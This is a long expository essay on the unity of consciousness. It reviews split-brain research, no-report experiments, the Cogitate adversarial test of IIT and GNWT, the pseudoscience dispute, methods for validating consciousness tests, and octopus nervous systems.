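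### Ordinary life

Outside the laboratory, these patients seem like anyone else. They hold conversations, and they say they feel the same as before the operation. In the first weeks, a few have a hand that seems to act by itself, but this usually passes. De Haan and colleagues think that a second conscious being in the right hemisphere, though unable to speak, would probably have made itself known somehow.

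Split-brain patients' unified behavior in everyday life is weaker evidence for a single consciousness than it seems. The two hemispheres share a body and a past, and because patients can normally move their eyes, both hemispheres see nearly the same things. Two conscious beings in that position might want the same things and seldom have reason to disagree. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has systematically observed how patients behave outside experiments.

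Some laboratory results don't fit the simple picture either. Most patients cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides match. But they can tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet or run parallel, and whether a dot that flashes on one side and then the other seemed to move. They can also report that something appeared on the left, and where. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when patients in the early studies said they saw "nothing", they may have meant they saw something they could not identify or name.

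### Pinto's experiments

The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They studied two patients whose scans confirmed that none of the corpus callosum remained. In five experiments, the patients had to detect, locate, identify or compare shapes and pictures, answering aloud or with either hand.

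In a study by Pinto and his colleagues, split-brain patients could not compare things on opposite sides of the visual field, as earlier studies had also found. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered with speech, the left hand or the right hand. This was also true on trials where they felt confident, which suggests that they were not just guessing, as people with blindsight do. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

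De Haan and colleagues describe a patient who matched pictures to pictures better when they appeared on the left, even if he answered aloud or with his right hand. He matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. His success depended on which hemisphere had seen the picture and what he had to match it to, but not on how he answered.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, a reply whose authors include Gazzaniga, offer three other explanations:

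- **Cross-cueing.** One hemisphere may pass information to the other through the body, for example by a tiny movement of the eyes or face. The patients had had many years since their operations to become good at this.
- **Remaining pathways.** Connections deep in the brain, which surgeons leave intact, may carry rough information about where something is.
- **Control of the hand on the same side.** Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, so a patient who points with her right hand may be using her right hemisphere.

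An older experiment shows how effective cross-cueing can be. Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed numbers from 2 to 9 in a patient's left visual field, and he named them correctly. But he took longer for higher numbers, and he admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers stood out. Someone who recorded only whether he answered correctly would have missed the counting. Pinto's group found that their patient was no slower to point when the information had to cross between hemispheres. This counts against cross-cueing, though the third explanation would account for it. Volz and colleagues complain that Pinto's group published no response times for the spoken answers.

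The third explanation also exposed a mistake about another patient. When he saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, he drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, as if he had combined the words. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. His two hemispheres had apparently taken turns controlling the same hand.

Neither group has many patients to study. Pinto's had two, and surgeons now perform so few complete operations that there may never be many more. Patients also differ in what the surgeon cut, and perhaps in how much language the right hemisphere had before surgery. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Volz, Hillyard and Bayne, agreed in their review that the evidence was not good enough to show whether a split brain has one conscious agent or two.

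### One centimetre of fibres

Research on newer patients has complicated the debate. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut with a man whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact because cutting further would have endangered him. The remaining fibres were at the back, in a part that mainly connects visual areas, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine what he saw but not what he felt.

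One man could indicate the matching finger on his other hand ten times out of ten when an experimenter touched a finger on one hand. A woman with a complete cut managed this only 4 times out of 30, though she was right all 26 times when she answered with the hand that had been touched. She also insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand.

Bekir and colleagues say that their patients with complete cuts showed none of the unity that Pinto's group reported. But these were short bedside tests, and some had very few trials. One man with a complete cut named three out of five objects in his left hand. That is too few trials to rule out guessing, but it hardly looks like total failure. The visual tests also required patients to count fingers, whereas de Haan and colleagues found the most consistent evidence of unity in simpler tasks, such as noticing a flash.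 The touch results are harder to reconcile with Pinto's view, because they concern location.

Brain scans gave similar results. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated in patients with partial cuts, but that a complete cut severely disrupted this coordination. Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that a critical section at the back of the brain may be enough for a unified conscious experience. The man with the partial cut had had six years to recover, and his brain may have rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres.

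Coordinated activity between the hemispheres is not a measure of unified experience. *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports scans of eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Activity in the two hemispheres matched more closely during the film, presumably because both were receiving the same sights and sounds. Two strangers in a cinema also have partly matching brain activity, and nobody thinks they share an experience.

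### Five readings of the same trial

Even if researchers agreed about everything that patients can do, they could still disagree about what the woman experiences when "key" and "ring" appear.

| Reading | What she experiences | The assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Two streams | "Key" in one stream of experience and "ring" in another | Contents that she cannot use together are not experienced together |
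| One stream | Both words together, though she cannot use them together | Experience can stay unified when access does not |
| Partial unity | Each word together with some third thing, such as boredom, but not with the other word | One experience can be unified with two others that are not unified with each other |
| Switching | Only one of the words at any moment | A hemisphere can read a word and guide a hand without experiencing anything |
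| No whole number of minds | Nothing that belongs to exactly one mind or exactly two | Minds are countable only when their contents fit together about as well as ours do |

#### Two streams

Lövgren argues for disunity in three steps. The patient can act intelligently on each word, so she probably experiences each of them. But she cannot use the two words together. He thinks the best explanation of this failure is that she does not experience them together.

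Bayne and Chalmers reject the last step because they think the operation may have destroyed only access unity. Lövgren replies that this would be a very odd case, since Block's man in conversation could have noticed the drill at any time by turning his attention to it, but the patient cannot attend to both words however hard she tries. Lövgren doubts that experience can have features the person cannot attend to.

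A split-brain patient who is shown a different word in each half of her visual field cannot combine the two, because the severed fibres keep information about one of them, such as "key", from reaching the part of her brain that speaks. This would be so whether she had one stream of experience or two, so her failure is not much evidence for divided experience. It looks like strong evidence only to someone who already thinks that experience goes together with access to information.

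Volz and colleagues also favour two streams, for a different reason. Patients can match a picture on the left to a related word and remember it. They can also find a target about twice as fast when half of the display appears on each side, which people with intact brains could not do in the same experiment. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could do so much without being conscious. They may well be right, but two conscious hemispheres could still contribute to a single experience.

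Even if there are two streams, there may not be two subjects. Lövgren concludes only that the patient's experience is disunified if she is one subject. Someone who counts one human animal as one subject will take this as a counterexample to the unity thesis. But counting subjects by streams makes the thesis trivial, as Duindam pointed out. In a 2018 book, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a patient has two minds but is one person, partly because neither mind can distinguish itself from the other.

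Both hemispheres could be conscious after the operation without having been separately conscious before it, because cutting something in half can create two things where there was one. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the 2004 article that introduced IIT, describes a simple model brain that forms one main conscious system until the connections between its halves are cut, and then forms two. Some critics disagree and argue that if both hemispheres are conscious after the operation, they must have been separately conscious before it. The philosopher Roland Puccetti accepted their inference and concluded that everyone has two minds.

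#### One stream

Pinto's group argues that a split-brain patient is a single conscious agent, which could mean either that the patient is one subject or that the patient's experiences are unified with one another. De Haan and colleagues define unified consciousness as having only one first-person perspective, which concerns only the number of subjects.

Pinto and colleagues suggest that being a split-brain patient might be like watching a film whose sound is out of step with the picture. A viewer of such a film still experiences the late sound and the picture together, which is why the mismatch is annoying. If the patients' experience is like this, it has phenomenal unity. But if the same agent saw "key" and saw "ring" without experiencing them together, she would be a disunified subject of the kind the unity thesis rules out. "Undivided consciousness", in Pinto's sense, could therefore support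 the thesis or refute it.

The argument for a single agent rests on the assumption that if a patient can report, with either hand or by voice, everything she sees, only one perceiver is making the reports. De Haan and colleagues point out that two perceivers who had learned to coordinate might produce the same reports. Scholars also dispute whether cross-cueing counts as coordination between two minds. The philosopher Adrian Downey thinks patients use their bodies and surroundings to replace the missing fibres, and that these external links are part of the patient's consciousness. On his view, a twitch of the cheek could help unify one mind, whereas Volz and colleagues would call it a signal between two streams.

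Theorists also tend to interpret the patients as their theories require. According to de Haan and colleagues, integrated information theory implies that consciousness is split, and global neuronal workspace theory seems to imply this too, since each hemisphere has its own frontal areas for broadcasting information. Defenders of Lamme's recurrent processing theory can say that consciousness remains whole. They note that when healthy people follow several moving objects at once, each hemisphere independently tracks the objects on the opposite side, yet people seem to see all the objects together. The comparison is imperfect, because healthy people can also *say* that they see them all together.

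#### Partial unity

The operation leaves the deeper parts of the brain connected, and emotional arousal seems to reach both hemispheres. Suppose a loud bang frightens the patient just as the two words appear. She might experience "key" together with her fear, and "ring" together with the same fear, but not "key" together with "ring". Her experience would then be partially unified, as Lockwood suggested.

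This would fit the mixture of failure and success in the experiments better than a simple division into two, but it requires a single experience of fear. A defender of two streams can reply that one process deep in the brain causes two similar experiences, one in each stream. The patient could not tell how many there were, as with Bayne and Chalmers's duplicate experiences of red, and a scan that located the process would not show the number either.

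#### Switching

Bayne, in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), argues that consciousness in these patients moves back and forth between the hemispheres. When the woman says "ring", activity in her left hemisphere makes her conscious of that word. When she reaches for the key, consciousness has moved to the right hemisphere. On this view, she never has both experiences at once, so her consciousness remains unified.

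An experiment with faces gives some support to the idea that the hemispheres take turns being in control. Sperry and two colleagues showed patients a face made from the left half of one person's and the right half of another's. When patients named the face, they mostly went by the half on the right. When they matched it to a picture, they mostly went by the half on the left, whichever hand they used. The task seems to have determined which hemisphere controlled the response.

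The visual search experiment is harder for Bayne to explain. Patients who search twice as fast when a display is divided seem to be using both hemispheres at once. He can answer that one of the searches is unconscious, but Lövgren thinks this concedes too much. In the key and ring trial, the patient shows that she understands each word, which in anyone else would be enough to conclude that they had experienced it. If such behaviour isn't evidence of experience in the idle hemisphere, it is hard to see what evidence could decide between the readings.

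#### No whole number

In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, Nagel (1971) argued that every obvious way of counting a split-brain patient's minds has a problem. The right hemisphere acts too intelligently to be an unconscious machine, but the patient behaves too much like one person in daily life to have two minds. If she has only one mind, he argued, we cannot imagine what it is like to be her when her hands search separately for a pencil and a toothbrush and each rejects the object the other is looking for. It is also implausible that a second mind appears during each experiment and vanishes afterward.

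Nagel concluded that split-brain patients have "no whole number of individual minds." Speaks (2006) explains in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness* that this may also cast doubt on the idea of a person, if a person is whatever has a single mind. In a footnote quoted in iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness*, Nagel observes that surgeons could also cut connections within a hemisphere, and asks why we should not then say that each hemisphere already contains several cooperating minds.

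There may be no fact about whether a split-brain patient has one first-person perspective or two, just as there may be no fact about whether two valleys with a low ridge between them are really one valley. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend a view of this kind in *Counting Subjects*, arguing that the number of subjects can be indeterminate because the processes behind consciousness are so complex. This is easier to understand than the possibility of one and a half perspectives, which De Haan and colleagues mention, since nobody knows what half a perspective would be.

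Nagel's argument depends on using integration to count minds. Someone who counts each animal as one subject will say that the patient is plainly one subject whose mind sometimes works unusually. That view gives a definite number, but it leaves open whether she experiences the two words together.

### Two people and one brain connection

Conjoined twins with linked brains are the reverse case. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue seems to connect their thalami, deep brain structures that relay sensory signals. In 2011, Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating some. Their family also says that each can sometimes see what the other is looking at.

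If this is right, the twins may tell us something that split-brain patients cannot, because both of them can talk. But the public evidence is very limited: it concerns one pair of twins and comes mostly from relatives, journalists and documentary films. The girls have spent their lives within inches of each other, and either might recognise what the other is eating from its smell, the movement of her jaw or what people at the table say. Researchers would have to rule out such cues, just as they do with split-brain patients.

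Even a perfect experiment might show only that information passes from one brain to the other. When Krista eats ketchup, the girls could share one experience of its taste, as Roelofs's view allows, or they could have two similar experiences with the same cause, as when two people listen to one radio through separate headphones. In either case, both girls would say they tasted ketchup.

People easily count the connected twins as two people and a split-brain patient as one. They seem to go by faces, voices and names, which are sensible ways to count people but poor evidence about which experiences occur together.

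### Could a better experiment settle it?

De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid the problem of shared control over the hands. A patient would silently choose one of four options and indicate her choice by imagining a particular activity. Researchers would then use a brain scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres kept making different choices, that would be good evidence that each was deciding for itself.

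Experiments on split-brain patients can establish a good deal about access unity because they test how patients use information. They already show that a person can use each of two contents without being able to use them together, and that this depends on the contents. For example, patients may be able to combine the directions of two lines but not the meanings of two words. Further work could show which fibres matter and how far patients recover.

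Phenomenal unity is hard to test because a patient with two streams would behave the same way as a patient with one stream and blocked access. Asking her doesn't help, because whichever hemisphere answers lacks the information to compare the two words. If a surgeon could reconnect her hemispheres a minute after the trial, she might say that she had seen "key" and "ring" together. But her answer would have the same weakness as other reports of unity from memory, because she might have first brought the two words together when she compared them afterward.

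## Laboratory tests of rival theories

Most laboratory studies of consciousness address a narrower question than whether experience is unified. Researchers show healthy adults a picture or a word and compare what happens in the brain when they consciously see it with what happens when they don't, hoping the difference will help them choose between theories. Defenders of GNWT and of higher-order theories mostly expect the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to be essential, while defenders of IIT and of Lamme's recurrent processing theory expect areas at the back to be enough.

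### Comparing the seen with the unseen

In a typical experiment, a word flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it. With the right timing, the participant says she saw the word on about half the trials. The word is the same every time, so the experimenter subtracts the brain activity on "unseen" trials from the activity on "seen" trials and attributes the difference to consciousness.

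The subtraction works only if participants report a word whenever they experience it. If people can experience more than they report, as Sperling's observers believed they did, some "unseen" trials may include an experience of the word. The experimenter would then subtract the activity responsible for the experience and keep only the activity responsible for access.

The remainder can also include processes other than experience. A participant who sees the word also recognises it, remembers it briefly and decides which button to press. These processes use the prefrontal cortex, so its activity on "seen" trials might have nothing to do with experience.

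When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, a person usually sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, and so on, although nothing on the screen changes. Early scans of this effect, called binocular rivalry, showed activity specific to faces or houses at the back of the brain, and stronger frontal activity whenever the perceived picture switched. Many researchers concluded that the back of the brain supplies the content and the front makes it conscious. Block replies in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019) that the frontal activity could have come from attention to the switch or from pressing a key to report it.

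### Experiments without reports

In a no-report experiment, researchers infer what a person is seeing from something other than the person's report. Frässle and colleagues, whose 2014 study Block describes, showed people stripes moving left in one eye and right in the other. People in this situation see the motion alternate between the two directions. Their eyes slowly follow the motion they see and then jerk back, so researchers can use a camera to tell which way the stripes seem to be moving. Frässle's team first checked these eye movements against people's reports, then scanned people who had no reports to make or other task to do. Prefrontal activity at the switches was now minor compared with activity further back, and the team concluded that the prefrontal activity reflects introspection and action rather than perception.

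Other researchers then got a different result from monkeys. They placed electrodes, which can pick up activity that a scanner misses, in the prefrontal cortex. They could tell from the recordings which way the stripes seemed to be moving. Nobody had trained these monkeys to tell the directions apart, so the monkeys were probably not silently preparing to report the direction.

Block thinks this still doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex helps produce the experience, because monkeys that don't have to report what they see may still think about it. The monkeys spent hours looking at moving stripes with nothing else to do. A bored monkey might think about the upward motion while the stripes seem to go up and about the downward motion while they seem to go down, and the electrodes could be recording those thoughts.

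He therefore wants experiments in which the experience changes but people's thoughts about it do not. His example is a study by Brascamp and colleagues, who showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots. Every 300 milliseconds, all the dots changed direction. When the two eyes saw dots of different colours, people easily noticed when one eye's pattern replaced the other's. When the dots were all one colour, people could not tell these switches from the changes of direction. To check that people were not seeing a blend of the two patterns, Brascamp's team gave one eye more dots than the other, and people mostly reported a density that matched one eye's pattern. The scanner detected prefrontal differences at the switches when the colours differed, but none when they were the same.

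Block concedes that the scanner may have been too coarse to detect small changes in the prefrontal cortex, and that electrodes might still detect some. He also notes that the design would rule out some higher-order theories from the start, since on those theories an experiment that removes "post-perceptual" thoughts also removes the experience. Researchers who call these thoughts "post-perceptual" assume that the experience comes before the thinking.

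No-report experiments still depend partly on reports. Frässle's team trusted eye movements as a sign of experience only because the movements had matched what people said. If reports miss some experiences, a measure calibrated against them could miss the same ones.

### What 412 experiments supported

With so many methods to choose from, researchers could go on finding support for different theories. To examine how often this happens, Yaron and colleagues (2022) built ConTraSt, a public database of 412 experiments from 365 articles published between 2001 and 2019. In every article, the researchers related their results to GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory or higher-order theory. Yaron's team recorded their conclusions without assessing whether they were right.

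Researchers designed only 35% of the 412 experiments to test a theory's predictions. In another 41%, they used a theory afterwards to interpret their results, and the rest mentioned one in the introduction without deriving a clear hypothesis from it. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and 7% tested predictions from more than one. Cleeremans writes in *Theory as adversarial collaboration* that the vast majority mentioned only one theory. He gives no figure, but the team's counts for the four theories add up to 477, so at most 65 experiments discussed more than one theory and at least 84% discussed only one.

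The team then trained a computer program to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, whether it supported each of three theories (too few experiments concerned higher-order theory). The program was right about 80% of the time, whereas a program given only how often each theory won support would have been right about 68% of the time. The methods therefore carried some information about the conclusion, though less than the 80% figure suggests.

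The best predictor of which theory an experiment supported was whether it compared whole states, such as being awake and being under anaesthetic, or particular contents, such as a face that people saw and one they missed. States were compared in 79% of the experiments that supported integrated information theory. Contents were studied in 73% of those that supported global neuronal workspace theory and 97% of those that supported recurrent processing theory. Whether people reported their experience also helped predict which theory an experiment supported, partly because someone under anaesthetic cannot give a report.

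Mudrik, who helped to build the database, thinks these differences in method may bias the literature towards confirming theories. Cleeremans answers that they need not indicate bias, since the theories may concern different aspects of consciousness. He is probably right about much of the pattern. When Yaron's team analysed experiments on states and on contents separately, the choice of methods predicted which theory an experiment supported only slightly better than chance, or not detectably better. A researcher might reasonably study anaesthesia to find out why it makes people lose consciousness, without intending to support IIT.

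GNWT's defenders expect the brain activity that marks consciousness to come later than defenders of recurrent processing do. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those that supported GNWT found the activity at 340 milliseconds on average, and those that supported recurrent processing found it at 228. Researchers also reported the P3, a well-known brain wave, anywhere from 130 to 908 milliseconds after the stimulus. With such a wide range of times to choose from, both groups could find what they expected without cheating.

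### A test that both sides agreed to

An adversarial collaboration is meant to reduce this freedom. Researchers with opposing theories agree on an experiment in advance, and neutral researchers carry it out. The Cogitate Consortium began planning one for IIT and GNWT in 2018. It published the design in Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, several months before it announced results. The results appeared in *Nature* as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

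The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so half the pictures in each block belonged to categories they could ignore. The team was especially interested in brain activity during these irrelevant pictures, since participants had no reason to prepare a response to them.

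The team used three recording methods that made up for one another's weaknesses. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates changes in blood flow fairly precisely but is slow. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond but locates them less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Electrodes record activity precisely in both place and time, but only in the areas where surgeons have put them.

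The theories' proponents took no part in collecting or analysing the data. They had registered three predictions, with rules for passing and failing.

| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from GNWT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back; adding the front gives nothing extra | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas revealed the category; only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned; adding the front did not help |
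| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal response at the start, but not the predicted one at the end |
| Which areas become synchronised? | Areas for faces or objects with early visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts | Areas for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; the agreed measure found no support for GNWT, but a second measure did |

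The strongest evidence against GNWT was the absence of a predicted response when a picture disappeared. A person's experience changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen, so GNWT's defenders had expected the brain to broadcast the change. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses to both the picture's appearance and its disappearance. The electrodes were evidently sensitive enough, because many responded when the pictures appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected the pictures' disappearance. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which particular face or object a person was looking at. Participants could see which face it was, so either this part of their experience does not depend on prefrontal broadcasting or the methods failed to detect the information.

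IIT narrowly passed the second test under the agreed rules. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Information about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second, although the face still looked the same. The clearest failure was the absence of the lasting synchrony that IIT's proponents had predicted. This prediction came closest to the question of unity, because they expected synchrony to reflect the binding of a face's general category to its particular features and location. But even a success would have concerned only the features of one object, and would not have shown whether someone's sight of a face is unified with the sounds and aches she experiences at the same time.

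#### How each side responded

IIT's proponents said the results supported their view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. But finding information there does not show that it is sufficient, because every participant also had a working prefrontal cortex. The proponents attributed the failure to find the predicted synchrony to a shortage of electrodes in early visual areas, which had only 12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

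*GNW theoretical framework*, a reply in defence of GNWT, counts several predictions as confirmed, including a brief burst of activity 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, regardless of the picture's duration or relevance to the task. It also objects that people saw every picture clearly, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim, which is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as a general refutation of the theory. But if people consciously see a picture disappear without the predicted broadcast, that broadcast is not necessary for the experience, and an experiment can show this without including unseen pictures.

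Both sides could make these replies because the experiment tested their proposals about where and when things happen in the human brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise those proposals and keep the central theory. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, expects this result when theories disagree about what consciousness is, not just what it does. Still, the two sides agreed on what would count as failure and each admitted a failure, which had rarely happened in the previous twenty years.

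The tests also relied on assumptions that both sides shared. To check that participants had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures, the team ran a separate experiment with a surprise memory test, but remembering a picture requires access to it. This matters little here, because hardly anyone doubts that people experience a large picture shown in front of them for half a second. The assumption that the experience lasts as long as the picture is more debatable. Two members of the consortium, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that researchers have reached an impasse by assuming that waking life is a continuous stream of experience. They suggest that experience may have an uneven rhythm, like ragtime. If so, a participant might not experience a face for the whole time it is on the screen, and researchers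 would be wrong to look for brain activity that lasts exactly as long as the picture.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its results in New York in June 2023. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that press reports mentioned only two theories out of dozens and called IIT "leading" or "well-established". Her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a protest. He had also reviewed the Cogitate paper for *Nature* and, as The New York Times (2025) reports, judged that it did not meaningfully test the theories. In September, 124 researchers wrote in an open letter that, until IIT as a whole is testable, "the pseudoscience label should indeed apply" (quoted in Daily Nous, *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*).

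A longer version of their case appeared in Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientific theory must make claims that someone could test, at least in principle.
2. IIT's central claim is that consciousness is integrated information, which phi measures.
3. Nobody could calculate phi for a brain, even in principle.
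4. The theory also implies that simple grids are conscious even when they are inactive, and this would have no observable effects.
5. The experiments that people describe as tests of IIT do not test its central claim.
6. So the central claim is not scientific.

Klincewicz and colleagues worry that IIT could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients or animal welfare before there is good evidence for the theory. They do not object to research that IIT merely inspired, such as studies of the complexity of brain activity in people who are awake or asleep.

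The third step proves less than it seems to, because scientists often test a theory whose equations they cannot solve for a real object by working out what should happen in simpler cases or on average. The fourth step is more serious, but it applies to other theories too. If a defender of GNWT says that a signal confined to one sensory area comes with no experience, that claim has no observable effects either, because a person could not report such an experience if she had it. Critics who require observable effects should hold their own theories to the same standard, which would leave most of them with a theory of access.

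Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, present the dispute as one between critics who start from what a system computes or does and IIT's proponents, who start from experience itself. This description fits many of the signatories well enough, but someone could start from experience and still want to know how IIT could be shown to be wrong. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, also examine the charge of pseudoscience critically and consider what the field can learn from it.

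"Pseudoscience" usually suggests that people are avoiding tests or ignoring the results. The word seems wrong for IIT's proponents, who registered their predictions, let other people run the experiment and accepted that one prediction had failed. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the experiment could have refuted only a small part of the theory. But this was also true of GNWT, and two signatories of the longer critique have since extended their doubts to both theories. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* in October that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth.

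### Later collaborations

Several other groups have since published plans for adversarial collaborations. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys and mice. These include interventions on the prefrontal cortex, which could show whether perception depends on that region or only coincides with activity there. But researchers will have to infer what the animals experience from their behaviour or brain activity, so they must still choose which signs of experience to trust.

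The INTREPID consortium is comparing IIT with two theories in which the brain predicts its own sensory input. According to one of these, active inference, what a person consciously sees changes only when she actively samples the world, by moving her eyes or shifting her attention. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, plan to test this with an illusion in which a spot seems to vanish from among moving shapes. Participants will either move their eyes to where the spot was or keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that the same image crosses the retina in both cases. If the theory is right, the spot should reappear sooner when they move their eyes. Participants will press a button when they see it again, so this test also depends on reports. The team was still collecting data when it published the plan in December 2025.

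Another INTREPID experiment bears directly on the charge that nobody can test IIT's central claims. It uses the blind spot that everyone has where the optic nerve leaves the eye. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, IIT predicts that differences in how neurons are connected should distort the experience of space even where the neurons are inactive. Few other theorists would expect inactive neurons to have this effect. If people's judgements of space near the blind spot showed the predicted distortion, this would be better evidence for IIT than anything in the Cogitate results, though rivals would look for neural activity that could explain it. If there were no distortion, IIT's proponents would have trouble attributing the failure to the choice of brain area.

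All three papers are plans and contain no results. The INTREPID researchers ask people to wait for the combined results of all their experiments before judging the outcome. Each theorist has stated in advance how confident they are in each prediction, so a failed prediction will count for more if the theorist was sure of it.

### Checking a test without an agreed measure

Even if one of these theories passed every test on healthy adults, a doctor would still need to know that it worked for newborns before using it to find out whether a newborn feels pain from a heel prick. Medical researchers usually check a new test against one they already trust, such as when they compare a quick test for an infection with a slower laboratory method. The trusted method for consciousness in adults is to ask them what they experience, but there is no trusted method for newborns.

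Tim Bayne and colleagues, in *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024), propose working outwards from the people who can answer. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Find several tests that work in healthy adults, whose reports researchers can check.
2. Apply them to a group that is similar in most respects, such as patients with brain injuries.
3. If the tests agree, trust them more. If they disagree, look for the reason and revise the tests or the theory behind them.
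4. Repeat this with a group that is a little less similar.

Tests on unresponsive patients show how the second and third steps could work. Researchers can ask a patient who cannot move to imagine playing tennis, and look for the brain activity that healthy people produce when they imagine it. A patient who succeeds has understood the request and followed it, which is good evidence of consciousness. Failure is much weaker evidence that a patient is unconscious. Block asks whether some patients might be conscious without enough cognition to imagine anything on request. To find such patients, doctors need a test that requires no cooperation, such as stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. If patients who pass the tennis test also show a complex response, doctors have some reason to treat the same response as evidence of consciousness in a patient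 who fails the tennis test.

The early history of the thermometer suggests that researchers can make progress in this way. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains that to use mercury as a thermometer, someone has to know that it expands evenly as it gets hotter, but they cannot check this without already having a thermometer. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between, and nobody had a correct thermometer to show which was right. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for instruments that at least agreed with others of the same kind. He found that mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings, and that air thermometers were more consistent. Later physicists developed a theory of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and used it to correct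 the air thermometers. People who started with only their sense of hot and cold eventually built instruments that could show when that sense was wrong.

The comparison is encouraging, but it works only if there is one thing to measure. Bayne and colleagues similarly assume that consciousness is a natural kind, a category like water or gold whose members share an underlying nature that scientists can discover. If "consciousness" covers several processes that merely occur together in healthy adults, tests that agree in adults could give different results in newborns even if none of the tests is faulty.

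Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if the tests share a source of error. Two tests might agree about brain-injured patients because both are affected by how much healthy tissue is left. More fundamentally, researchers first choose tests because they match adults' reports, so all the tests could miss the same experiences that people can't report.

Thermometer makers had more ways to detect this kind of mistake, because temperature affects almost everything. It melts wax, changes the pressure of a gas and determines which way heat flows, whatever anyone thinks temperature is. Researchers do not yet agree on any comparable effects of experience apart from access. If the newborn's brain gave a complex response to a magnetic pulse but showed no sign of widespread broadcasting, researchers would have two conflicting results and no third measure that both sides trusted.

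## Animals and AI systems that may lack a single unified experience

Split-brain patients grew up with connected hemispheres, but some animals never have them, and engineers could build machines with even stranger designs. Anyone who defines consciousness as unified experience has to decide how to describe these animals and machines before knowing what, if anything, they feel.

### Octopuses

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of vertebrates such as dogs. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, puts 350 million of them in the eight arms, or about 44 million per arm. The central brain has only 45 to 50 million, and most of the rest are in two lobes that process signals from the eyes. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, these lobes and the arms. That is roughly one fibre for every 17,000 neurons, whereas the human corpus callosum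 has one for every 64 neurons in the cerebral cortex.

An octopus's brain seems to choose an action, while the arms control the details of the movement. Researchers who stimulated the brain's highest movement centres made several arms move in the same way, but could not get one particular arm to move by itself. A severed arm can still grip for up to three hours. If someone pricks it, it pulls away and bends so that its suckers are likely to touch the needle. Carls-Diamante suggests that each arm might have a simple field of consciousness. In an intact octopus these fields might merge into the brain's, so that an arm would have a separate experience only after it came off.

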